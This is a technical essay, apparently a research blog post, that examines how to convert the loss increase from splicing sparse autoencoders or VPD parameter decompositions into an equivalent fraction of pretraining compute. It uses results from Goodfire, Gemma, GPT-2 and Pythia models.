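In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of the reconstruction error vector, and over 90% of its length, with a linear function of the original activation. Systematic errors are easier to compensate for than random ones, which may be why adapting a single layer achieves most of the improvement in Gemma.

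The remaining difference between reconstructions and real activations can be subtle. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a test that moves one activation step by step towards another and records where the model's response changes fastest. On average this happened at step 41.1 for real target activations, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of them and 52.5 for random targets. Splicing in the reconstructions still raises the model's loss considerably.

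### When splicing lowers the loss

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINO, and found several layers where splicing one in lowered the loss. At layer 7 of DINO, the loss fell from 1.885 to 1.869 nats. If an SAE lowered the invented language model's loss by the same 0.016 nats, the formula would give a compute-equivalent fraction of 150%.

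Loss recovered also exceeds 100% in these cases, sometimes by a wide margin. Splicing an SAE into the output of CLIP's last MLP layer lowered the loss by about 0.003 nats. Zeroing that output raised the loss by only about 0.006 nats, so the SAE scored 136%.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise from the activations, but they consider the mechanism unclear. It's also unclear how much the CLIP results mean, because CLIP's intact loss barely reflects what the model can do. That loss was 6.762 nats, only 0.15 better than the 6.908 of a uniform guess among 1,000 image classes. The DINO SAE was not usefully sparse, with an average of 1,086 active latents per image patch for activations with 768 entries.

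Still, the formula expresses the result as extra pretraining, although none took place. The same caution applies below 100%, because a loss increase can combine information the SAE lost with noise it removed, and the compute figure reflects only the net effect.

### Does a spliced model behave like a smaller one?

The conversion makes it natural to think of the spliced model as a smaller model with the same loss. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving the same tasks to a spliced model and an intact smaller model with equal loss on the same text. Some published scores provide indirect evidence.

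Chen and colleagues tested their Gemma models on MMLU, the exam benchmark that came up in the replies to Bushnaq, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with standard errors of up to half a point:

| Model | Test | Intact | Spliced | Spliced, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
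| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

The adapters recovered between a quarter and a little under half of the lost accuracy, roughly in line with the 30% to 55% of the loss gap they closed. Without an SAE in place, the adapted models scored about the same as the originals, so the adapters did no obvious harm to the models' general abilities.

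The spliced 27B model scores about the same as the intact 9B model on both tests, which fits fairly well with treating it as a smaller model. But the intact 9B and 27B models are only 2.1 points apart on MMLU, so that test barely distinguishes them. The spliced 9B model still scores far higher than the intact 2B model on MMLU, but it falls about halfway between the intact 2B and 9B models on HellaSwag, so the two tests imply different equivalent sizes for it. Chen and colleagues don't report the losses of all these models on the same text, so we can't check whether the spliced 9B model's loss would match either size.

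Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, found that loss does not always track accuracy. They spliced Bloom's SAEs into GPT-2 small and tested it on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. The intact model got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right. SAEs in early layers did little harm, and those in late layers did appreciably more. Splicing at layer 10 and at layer 11 gave about the same loss on these questions, but layer 11 gave fewer correct answers. Conversely, the spliced model sometimes answered correctly even though splicing had lowered the probability of the correct answer, because it had lowered the probabilities of the wrong answers more.

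The Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one, was a harsher test. The intact model scored 41.9%. Its score fell to about 0% with an SAE in one of the early layers, and to about two thirds of the intact score with one in a later layer. Most of the failure is explained by the length of the passages, which exceeds the 128 tokens on which Bloom had trained his SAEs. A smaller model with the same loss on short texts as the model with these early-layer SAEs would presumably have scored lower than the intact model without failing completely.

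## A 67-million-parameter model replaced by its parameter components

Most of the compute figures so far come from replacing a model's activations in one place. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported figures for replacing nearly every weight matrix in a model. Bushnaq, who had made the Chinchilla estimate, was by then at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Because the team had trained the model themselves, they could use the complete training run as the reference curve.

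### Splitting the weights

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. About 39 million of those parameters are in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into predictions at the output. The decomposition leaves out the embedding and covers the other 28 million parameters, which are in 24 matrices, six per layer.

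An SAE decomposes the activations that pass through a model. The Goodfire method, called VPD, decomposes the matrices that compute them. It writes each matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + leftover

Each term, which the paper calls a subcomponent, responds to a single direction v in the matrix's input and writes a single direction u to its output. The leftover is the matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. The team allowed for 38,912 subcomponents across the model, and about 10,000 of them were in use after training.

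Only some subcomponents should matter on any given token. A separate network takes the model's activations as input and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent on that token, wholly or partly, doesn't change the prediction. On average, 205 subcomponents per token have an importance above 0.

Training pushes the importances towards zero while checking that the predictions are preserved. The check multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, a number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 is always kept in full and one with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training draws some masks at random and finds others by searching for the combination that damages the predictions most.

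### Pretraining compute recovered

The team's score, pretraining compute recovered, is the fraction of the original training run completed when the intact model's validation loss matched the decomposed model's. The run lasted 100,000 steps of equal size, so a score of 11.8% means the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps.

The paper reports the score for six ways of setting the masks, all without the leftover. The loss increases here come from its rounded losses:

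| Subcomponents kept on each token | Loss (nats) | Loss increase | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| All, each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
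| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

With every subcomponent at full strength, only the leftover is missing. This row shows how closely the subcomponents add up to the original matrices, but not whether a few of them are enough on a given token.

The random strengths test whether the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are really unneeded. A subcomponent with importance 0 is still present at half strength on average. The next row removes the unneeded subcomponents completely and keeps only the 205 or so that the method identifies as necessary. This is the nearest equivalent to splicing in an SAE, which drops every inactive latent.

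The last three rows are even stricter. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 makes little difference, which suggests that few subcomponents with very small importances have much effect. Multiplying each subcomponent by its importance weakens all those with an importance below 1, including ones the model needs at nearly full strength.

### 0.01 nats for 18% of the compute

Leaving out the leftover raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 6.65% to 6.59%. Nobody would notice this change in the model's output, but the score drops by almost 18 percentage points.

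This is because the training curve is nearly flat at the end. The last 17,600 steps lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so a reconstruction error that raises the loss by that much is equivalent to losing all of those steps. At higher losses, the same increase removes far fewer points. Going from 2.94 to 3.02 is an increase eight times as large, but it removes less than four points, though that is still about a third of the remaining compute.

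Scores near the top of the scale are therefore much more sensitive to small errors in the loss than scores around 10%. Because the losses are rounded to two decimals, the true increase for the 82.4% row could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02 nats. The choice of test text or ordinary fluctuation between steps could also shift the validation loss by a few thousandths of a nat, which would move that score by several points.

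Almost none of this shows up on the zero-ablation scale. In the team's web version of the paper, zeroing all of the model's weight matrices gives a KL divergence of about 67 nats. If the loss rises by a similar amount, loss recovered is about 99.5% even for the worst row in the table.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same measure, which they call "compute ratio". They train models with removable modules, so that a developer can switch off a model's knowledge of virology, for example, and they use the ratio to measure how much of the capability remains. In one test on children's stories, switching off a module left the model with a compute ratio of 0.61 on that module's topic.

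Their procedure deals with some of the noise. They record the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training, pool the runs from several random seeds, and fit a smooth curve,

L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the training step. They then read both the modified model's loss and the ordinary model's final loss off this curve and divide one step count by the other. If the fit is slightly wrong at the end of training, the ordinary model still scores 1 on average. The curve has no irreducible loss, which allows a model that beats the ordinary one to get a finite score above 1. The lack of a floor is harmless within the range of the recorded losses but would be risky beyond it.

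### Checkpoints with a high learning rate

Even with a smooth fit, reading compute off a model's own training run has a more basic problem. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually starts high and falls towards the end. Large updates explore quickly but keep the weights jittering around a good solution. As the updates shrink, the weights settle and the loss drops.

Goodfire's model followed a cosine schedule, the most common one, with the learning rate ending at 10% of its peak. Leaving aside a short warm-up, the learning rate after a fraction p of the run is

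peak × (0.55 + 0.45·cos(πp))

At the points in the run corresponding to 11.8% and 26.9% in the table, the learning rate was still at 97% and 85% of its peak, so neither checkpoint had benefited from small updates. If the team had planned a run to end after 11,800 steps, the learning rate would have fallen to 10% of its peak by then, and the loss would have been lower.

The original model's training curve lies above the curve that a set of finished, shorter runs would give. If a decomposed model has a loss of 2.94, it matches the original model after 11.8% of its training steps, but a run planned to be short might have reached that loss with 9% of those steps. The first percentage is higher because it compares the decomposition with an unfinished model.

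Several groups have documented the effect. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) trained a 210-million-parameter model with cosine schedules of different lengths and found that the best model at any step was always the one whose schedule ended there. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) warns that, for the same reason, a scaling law fitted to final losses gives biased results when applied to intermediate steps.

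The size of this effect is harder to estimate. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a 78-million-parameter model, close in size to Goodfire's. Its final loss was 3.15 nats in their main run and 3.09 with cosine learning-rate decay. Late in the main run, loss was proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.020. At that rate, matching the 0.06-nat improvement without the decay would take about 2.6 times as many steps.

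A gap of 0.06 nats would lower the 26.9% in Goodfire's table to about 16% and the 11.8% to about 9%. This assumes the gap is the same size in the Goodfire model and at both points in its run, which nobody has checked. The correction should be smaller 82.4% of the way through the run, because the learning rate had already fallen to 17% of its peak.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) gives some reason to think the problem is mild. It found that scaling laws fitted to whole training curves, including intermediate checkpoints, predict losses well, and says it is unknown whether differences in schedule are large enough to matter. But predictions here need to be more accurate than within a percent or two. At a loss of 2.84, a 2% error is 0.06 nats, which is the whole gap in the example.

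### Cheaper ways to get finished models

Training a separate model for every point on the curve would avoid the bias, and would be practical for a model of this size. A larger team could hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final phase. It could then branch off from any earlier checkpoint and run that final phase to get a finished model at a smaller budget. The 2024 study of training durations found that a final phase of about 20% of the steps is enough to match the cosine schedule, and that a smaller share is enough in long runs.

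Suppose a team wants finished models at 10%, 25% and 50% of its budget, each with a final phase lasting a fifth of its steps. The three branches take 2%, 5% and 10% of the budget, or 17% in total. Developers already branch runs this way for other reasons. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, explains that its runs kept a constant learning rate and branched off to produce completed checkpoints, because an intermediate checkpoint of a cosine run has already gone through part of its decay.

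Averaging weights may take even less compute. The study of training durations averaged the weights of a cosine run over short windows of steps, and the averaged checkpoints had about the same loss as completed shorter cosine runs. If this holds for other models, a team that saved the averages during training would get roughly the right reference curve with almost no extra compute.

### The comparison with GPT-4

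Bushnaq and colleagues write that pretraining compute recovered is rarely reported, and that the only other figure they know of is 10%, for the GPT-4 SAE. They consider their own result favourable because they decomposed a whole model and still recovered between 8% and 27%.

The upper end of that range isn't comparable to the GPT-4 figure. It comes from the row with random strengths, which leaves many unneeded subcomponents partly active, whereas the GPT-4 reconstruction contains only the active latents. The rows that keep only the necessary subcomponents score 8.0% to 11.8%, about the same as GPT-4's SAE.

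Part of Goodfire's advantage comes from its training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their subcomponents to preserve the model's final predictions while many subcomponents were masked at once, whereas OpenAI trained its SAE only to reconstruct activations. Earlier work on end-to-end SAEs found that training on the predictions can more than halve the loss increase. A tie would therefore not necessarily favour Goodfire, even though it replaced 24 matrices rather than one layer's activations, and Chen and colleagues found on Llama that errors from several SAEs compound badly.

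The same increase in loss also corresponds to a different fraction of compute for each model. If the GPT-4 SAE raised the loss by about 0.17 nats, as estimated earlier, the same increase would leave Goodfire's model with about 19% of its compute on its own curve. The 0.23-nat increase in Goodfire's model is equivalent to losing 88% of its compute, but the same increase in GPT-4 would be equivalent to losing about 95%.

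A footnote in the paper notes that the comparison assumes the two models are similarly compute-optimal, which may not hold. Goodfire's model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, far more than is compute-optimal for its size under the Chinchilla law. By that law, a model with about 250 million parameters trained on 5.6 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with roughly 40% of the compute.

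Extra text does little for a model that is limited by its size, so the small model's loss curve is unusually flat late in training. Under the Chinchilla formula, a loss increase of 0.13 nats is equivalent to keeping 34% of the model's compute if only the amount of text can shrink. On a curve of models that split their compute optimally, the same increase from the same starting loss is equivalent to keeping 53%. Goodfire's figures may therefore be lower than those for a model with a better balance of size and training text, while the learning-rate problem makes them too high. The formula is too crude to show which effect is larger, because it gives 34% where the model's own curve gave 27%, although a curve for finished runs ought to give the lower figure.

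OpenAI did not describe its reference curve, so nobody can recalculate the GPT-4 figure using Goodfire's definition. Because the models, training objectives and curves differ, comparing the 8% to 27% range with the 10% figure can't show which method explains more of its model.

### Transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids most of these problems. They trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers with them at once. This puts all the losses on the same scale.

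With the usual training objective, the transcoders raised the loss more than VPD did at the same sparsity. The best transcoders trained on the model's predictions instead did better than VPD. Transcoders trained and tested on inputs from the intact model raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats, which corresponds to about 18% of the pretraining compute on the Goodfire curve.

The same transcoders raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each received the output of the layers below it, errors included, instead of clean inputs. That left the model little better than one that had barely begun training. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors did better in that setting but failed on clean inputs, where they raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 nats. They had learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors as well as to imitate the layers.

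Counting subcomponents with an importance above 0, VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every test condition. The main table gives 0.23 for the same rule with all 24 matrices replaced, so the two sets of figures evidently aren't interchangeable. A compute figure for the transcoders would have ranged from respectable to almost nothing depending on the test, and reporting only the matching test would have made them look better than VPD.

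### Choosing the masks to do damage

The compute figures in the table all use masks that are random or set directly from the importances. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested masks chosen to do as much harm as possible, using gradient ascent to maximise the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The search can change only what was rated as unneeded, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays untouched. Each subcomponent gets one mask setting for a whole batch of 128 texts.

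| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the intact model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats. At 160 steps the damaged model is far worse than that, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. At 320 steps its divergence has risen much of the way to the 67 nats from zeroing every matrix. The team describes the decomposition as somewhat robust to 20 steps and not at all robust to 160.

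The compute score does not reveal this. Random masks raise the loss by 0.13 nats and recover 27% of the compute, which suggests that the unneeded subcomponents are irrelevant, but the search shows that some combinations of them matter. Even at 20 steps, the model would recover well under 8% of the compute if the loss rises by about as much as the KL divergence.

The explanations are meant to be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second text, running both sets together should still give the right prediction on each. This fails if a subcomponent that is unneeded on the first text interferes with the prediction there.

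Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger with a useless decomposition that has a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on one text, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The reconstruction is perfect on the training data, so it would recover 100% of the compute, but one could build it without looking inside the model. It is the parameter version of Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary. Requiring the reconstruction to hold when any combination of unneeded components is present rules it out, because the components would disrupt each other's predictions.

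The team also kept the strictest masks out of training. According to the paper, training on that test directly would make it trivial to get almost perfect reconstruction with only the necessary subcomponents, but this would not mean that the method had captured more of the model's computation. A future method could therefore score near 100% on the same measure and have a worse decomposition. In the forum announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the team reports that adversarial masks seemed important for identifying which subcomponents actually produced a given output, and takes this as a reason to doubt many published subnetworks found without them.

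Even a correct decomposition may not be fully robust, though. A model can store more circuits than it has neurons, and each inactive circuit then adds a little interference. The interference normally cancels out, but a search could break the model by removing every circuit that pushes the output one way and keeping those that push it the other way. Using one setting for a whole batch makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, and the search can adjust tens of thousands of masks.

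Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people would actually make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology, and the model should then behave as before on everything else. That combination is unlikely to be one that 320 steps of search would find, so the decomposition may hold up in practice. They still suspect that much higher robustness is achievable and list its absence as a limitation of the method.

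## The Pythia models: reading the equivalent off smaller siblings

Goodfire trained its model itself, so it could use the complete training run as its reference curve. For a public model, the curve can come from smaller models in the same family, as Gao pointed out when Conmy objected to the cost. This method requires the intact losses of several models in the family and at least one spliced loss, all measured on the same text. Delisle and Tan published these numbers for four Pythia models in an appendix but did not convert them into compute. The percentages in this section are calculated from their losses.

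### Nine models, one recipe for the autoencoders

Delisle and Tan studied massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first one. Because of them, a single direction holds nearly all of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, one direction holds 96%. An ordinary SAE has to use latents to rebuild that direction, and on the affected tokens in Pythia-1.4B, about 63 of the 64 active latents point partly along it. They propose a fix called bypass, which subtracts the component along that direction before the SAE encodes the activation and adds the exact value back afterwards, so the SAE only has to reconstruct the rest.

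Each SAE reads the residual stream after the middle layer, has four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and keeps 64 of them active per token. Delisle and Tan trained it on 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with each paragraph cut off at 128 tokens. They measured the loss increase on 256 held-out sequences, using one SAE per model from a single random seed:

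| Model | Intact loss | Loss increase | Spliced loss | Loss increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.958 | 0.081 | 4.038 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 4.716 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.112 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 2.814 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 2.625 | 0.065 |
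| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 3.196 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.965 | 0.078 |

The test is fairly easy because the SAEs were trained on the same kind of text. On GPT-2 small, this SAE has 3,072 latents and raises the loss by 0.08 nats. Bloom's SAE at a nearby layer has eight times as many latents, though slightly fewer active per token, and raises the loss on general web text by about 0.14 nats. So the compute figures below apply to short passages of Wikipedia, and the same SAEs would probably do worse on code or conversation.

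### What the Pythia models share

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built the Pythia models for studying how models change with size and training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight used the same tokenizer and trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens in the same order, so compute in this family is proportional to the number of parameters. Pythia-1.4B has 21% of the parameters of Pythia-6.9B and therefore used about 21% of the compute.

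The shared tokenizer also makes the losses directly comparable. On the same test sequences, each of the four Pythia models made 17,571 predictions, while the other models in the table made between 17,558 and 18,097.

Compute is only approximately proportional to parameter count for the smallest models. About 73% of Pythia-70M's parameters are in the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. The input table takes almost no compute, since the model looks up one row per token, but the output table is used in a full matrix multiplication. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out both tables when comparing sizes. For comparing compute, it makes more sense to leave out only the input table, which lowers the percentages in this section by one to three points.

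Delisle and Tan's Pythia-70M also differs slightly from the other models because it comes from a second set that EleutherAI trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The cleaned text has 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times to train on as many tokens as the standard models. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing duplicates, so the 70M model's loss is probably close to the standard version's.

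### Pythia-6.9B with an autoencoder is about as good as Pythia-1.4B

With the SAE in place, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205 nats on this text, slightly worse than the 3.190 of intact Pythia-1.4B, which was trained with a fifth of the compute. If zero ablation reduces Pythia-6.9B to uniform guessing, the SAE's loss recovered is 97%.

This is the cleanest conversion available from public numbers, because the two losses are only 0.015 nats apart and the estimate therefore hardly depends on the shape of any curve. That gap could easily be noise on a sample of this size. An error of 0.02 nats in either loss would move the estimate by only about two percentage points.

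Bypass lowers the spliced loss to 3.180, slightly better than Pythia-1.4B's and equivalent to about 22% of the compute. Delisle and Tan's correction removes 11% of the loss increase, which raises the compute equivalent by two or three percentage points.

Pythia-6.9B was trained on 44 tokens per parameter, which is almost exactly optimal under the Chinchilla formula, but Pythia-1.4B was trained on 212, far more than is efficient. According to the formula, a better balanced model would match Pythia-1.4B's loss with about four fifths of its compute. With the SAE spliced in, Pythia-6.9B's loss is therefore equivalent to about 19% of its pretraining compute when compared with its actual siblings, and perhaps 15% when compared with models that make the best use of their compute.

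These two models would also be a good pair for the missing test of whether a spliced model behaves like an intact smaller one with the same loss, since both models and the SAEs are public.

### Estimating the models in between

The spliced losses of the other Pythia models fall between the losses of intact siblings that are far apart in size. The simplest way to estimate the equivalent size is to interpolate linearly between the two neighbours, using loss against the logarithm of the parameter count. Spliced Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.298, which is 14% of the way from intact Pythia-1.4B (3.190) to intact Pythia-160M (3.953). Moving 14% of the way from 1.41 billion parameters to 162 million on a logarithmic scale gives 1.04 billion, or 74% of the original parameter count. The same method gives 80% for Pythia-160M.

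Both figures are too high, because each halving of a Pythia model's size raises the loss more as the models get smaller. The increase per halving is about 0.10 nats between 6.9B and 1.4B, 0.24 between 1.4B and 160M, and 0.49 between 160M and 70M. Near Pythia-1.4B, the loss curve must therefore be flatter than the straight line from 1.4B to 160M, so the same loss increase corresponds to a larger cut in size.

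The bend in the loss curve also gives a lower limit. If the loss rose at the slower rate throughout, 0.10 nats per halving, an increase of 0.108 would correspond to a model 47% the size of Pythia-1.4B. If the curve keeps flattening as models grow, the true figure is therefore between 47% and 74%. The same reasoning gives 64% to 80% for Pythia-160M and 19% to 20% for Pythia-6.9B.

A smooth curve narrows the range. A power law with a constant, drawn through the three larger models, is

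L(N) = 2.767 + 0.423·(N / 1.41 billion)^(−0.476)

Three constants can fit any three points like these, so the fit alone is not evidence that the formula is right. But the formula also predicts a loss of 4.53 for Pythia-70M, and Delisle and Tan measured 4.54. The constant 2.767 is the loss that Pythia models would approach on this text as their size increased without limit, with training fixed at 300 billion tokens. It therefore includes both the irreducible loss and a penalty for limited training text.

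| Model | Straight line | Fitted curve | Fitted curve, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | – | 82% | 82% |
| Pythia-160M | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20% | 19% | 22% |

The straight line is off by 12 points for Pythia-1.4B but only about one point for Pythia-6.9B, whose spliced loss is close to a sibling's. Adding EleutherAI's Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters would remedy this, and running them on 256 short sequences would take minutes.

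Pythia-70M has no straight-line figure because its spliced loss is higher than any intact loss in the table, and the 82% is an extrapolation. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists Pythia models with 14 million and 31 million parameters, which could fill the gap. Almost all of those parameters are in the token tables, though, so the choice of which parameters to count matters more for these models.

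### Do larger models lose more?

The percentages fall steadily as the models grow, from about 82% to 19%. The slope of the reference curve and the relative size of the SAE also change with model size, so this drop alone doesn't show that SAEs capture less of larger models.

If splicing raised every model's loss by 0.108 nats, as it does for Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-160M would keep 83% of its compute, Pythia-1.4B 62% and Pythia-6.9B 40%. Much of the decline with model size therefore comes from the slope rather than from greater splicing damage, as Bushnaq's argument about better models implies.

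The SAEs also have less to work with relative to the model. All of them have 64 active latents per token, but the vector they have to describe gets eight times longer between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B. Delisle and Tan also gave every SAE the same 5 million tokens and 20,000 training steps, however many latents it had. In this table, a live latent is one that is active on at least about one token in a thousand, and the error is the share of variance the SAE misses outside the dominant direction:

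| Model | Entries in the vector | Latents | Live latents | Error | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 2,048 | 98% | 11% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 3,072 | 99% | 15% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 8,192 | 80% | 23% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 16,384 | 56% | 28% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 16,384 | 60% | 26% | 0.089 |

The SAEs for the larger models reconstruct less and leave more of their dictionaries unused. More active latents would help. On GPT-2 small, Delisle and Tan found that raising the number of active latents from 64 to 128 cut the reconstruction error from 15% to 11%, and doubling the dictionary size cut it to 13%. An SAE for Pythia-6.9B with a few hundred active latents and longer training would surely score above 19%, though it would also be less sparse.

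Relative size can't be the whole explanation either. Llama-3.1-8B has the same vector length as Pythia-6.9B, an SAE of the same size and nearly the same reconstruction error, yet its loss rises by only 0.089 nats, compared with 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B, the largest increase of the nine. Within the Pythia family, reconstruction error doubles between 70M and 1.4B while the loss increase shrinks. Something specific to Pythia-6.9B, or to its SAE, seems to make splicing unusually harmful. With Llama's loss increase, Pythia-6.9B would have kept about 46% of its compute.

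The table does show a decline with model size, but it covers four models with one SAE each. Separating the causes would require several SAEs of different sizes on each model, all measured on the same text.

### Bushnaq's 50%

The sibling comparison puts Pythia-6.9B above the 1% to 10% of pretraining compute that Bushnaq guessed for most SAEs, but far below the 50% that would have surprised him. Pythia-1.4B probably exceeds 50% with an SAE of only 8,192 latents, though the lower limit is 47%. A model with 1.4 billion parameters was already small when he wrote, so it may fall under the exception he made for tiny models.

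His guesses came from the Chinchilla curve, however, and on that curve these SAEs look much worse:

| Model | Siblings | Chinchilla, same training text | Chinchilla, compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 77% | 53% | 34% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62% | 42% | 31% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19% | 9% | 5% |

The middle column keeps the number of training tokens at 300 billion and shrinks only the model. This was Bushnaq's alternative measure, and the sibling comparison does the same. The middle column and the sibling comparison should agree, but they differ by up to a factor of two because model size matters more on Delisle and Tan's text than the Chinchilla formula predicts. The losses of intact Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B are 0.99 nats apart on that text, while the formula predicts a gap of only 0.48. This may be partly because Wikipedia is full of names and facts, which larger models remember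 better.

On the curve that Bushnaq used, Pythia-6.9B falls inside his range and none of the three reaches 50%. I trust the sibling figures more, because they come from the same text as the spliced losses. The comparison also suggests that his estimates for other models could be too low by about a factor of two wherever loss falls more with model size on the test text than it did on DeepMind's.

### The Llama, Qwen and Gemma rows

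The same procedure can't be applied to the other rows in Delisle and Tan's table. The table has only one Llama model and one Qwen model, so neither has a sibling to compare with. Their losses can't be read off the Pythia curve either, because intact Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B have losses of 2.725 and 2.510, both below the 2.767 that the fitted curve approaches as Pythia model size goes to infinity. Both models were trained on more and different text than Pythia, and they use different tokenizers.

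Gemma has two sizes, 2B and 9B, and the 9B model's spliced loss of 2.965 falls between their intact losses. Linear interpolation in parameters gives 63%. But Google trained the 9B model on about four times as much text as the 2B model, so the two differ much more in compute than in parameters. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to about 38%. Two models also aren't enough to show how much the curve bends between them, and both estimates are probably too high.

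### The same models by their own training curves

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of every Pythia model, so one can also use Goodfire's method to find how far into its own training each model had the spliced loss. Delisle and Tan didn't measure the checkpoints, but Saldaña Ulloa (2026) did in *Reading Without a Reader*, on different held-out text. Intact Pythia-160M ends training with a loss of about 3.91 on that text, close to the 3.95 in Delisle and Tan's table, so a rough comparison is possible if one adds only the loss increase from their table to 3.91.

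For Pythia-160M, the loss was 4.707 after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Splicing in the SAE adds 0.159 to the final loss, bringing it to 4.07. A straight line between the 2,000-step loss and the final loss, drawn on a logarithmic scale of steps, reaches 4.07 at 43% of the way through training. The true point is probably earlier because loss curves flatten. The estimate from the smaller sibling models was 77%.

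The contrast is far greater for Pythia-70M. Its loss was 4.969 after 2,000 steps, 4.728 after 4,000 and 4.595 after 8,000. If its final loss on this text is about 4.5, again close to Delisle and Tan's figure, the spliced loss is about 4.68. The model reached that loss after roughly 5,200 steps, or 4% of its training, whereas the estimate from the siblings was 82% for the same SAE. The 4% estimate would stay under 6% as long as the final loss is at least 4.42.

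Both figures can be right, because Pythia-70M was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and learned most of what a model its size could early in the run. If its final loss was about 4.5, the last 94% of the steps lowered it by only about 0.1 nats.

The 4% is, if anything, slightly too high, because the checkpoint at step 5,200 still had a learning rate near its peak. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that all Pythia sizes followed a cosine schedule over the same 143,000 steps.

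The choice between siblings and checkpoints should matter much less for Pythia-6.9B, whose size and training text are in balance. The Chinchilla formula shows this pattern, though its absolute figures are unreliable here. For Pythia-6.9B, it gives a compute equivalent of 9% if only the model shrinks and 8% if only the training text does. For Pythia-70M, the figures are 59% and 13%, so the choice of curve can greatly change the compute equivalent a team reports for a small, heavily trained model.
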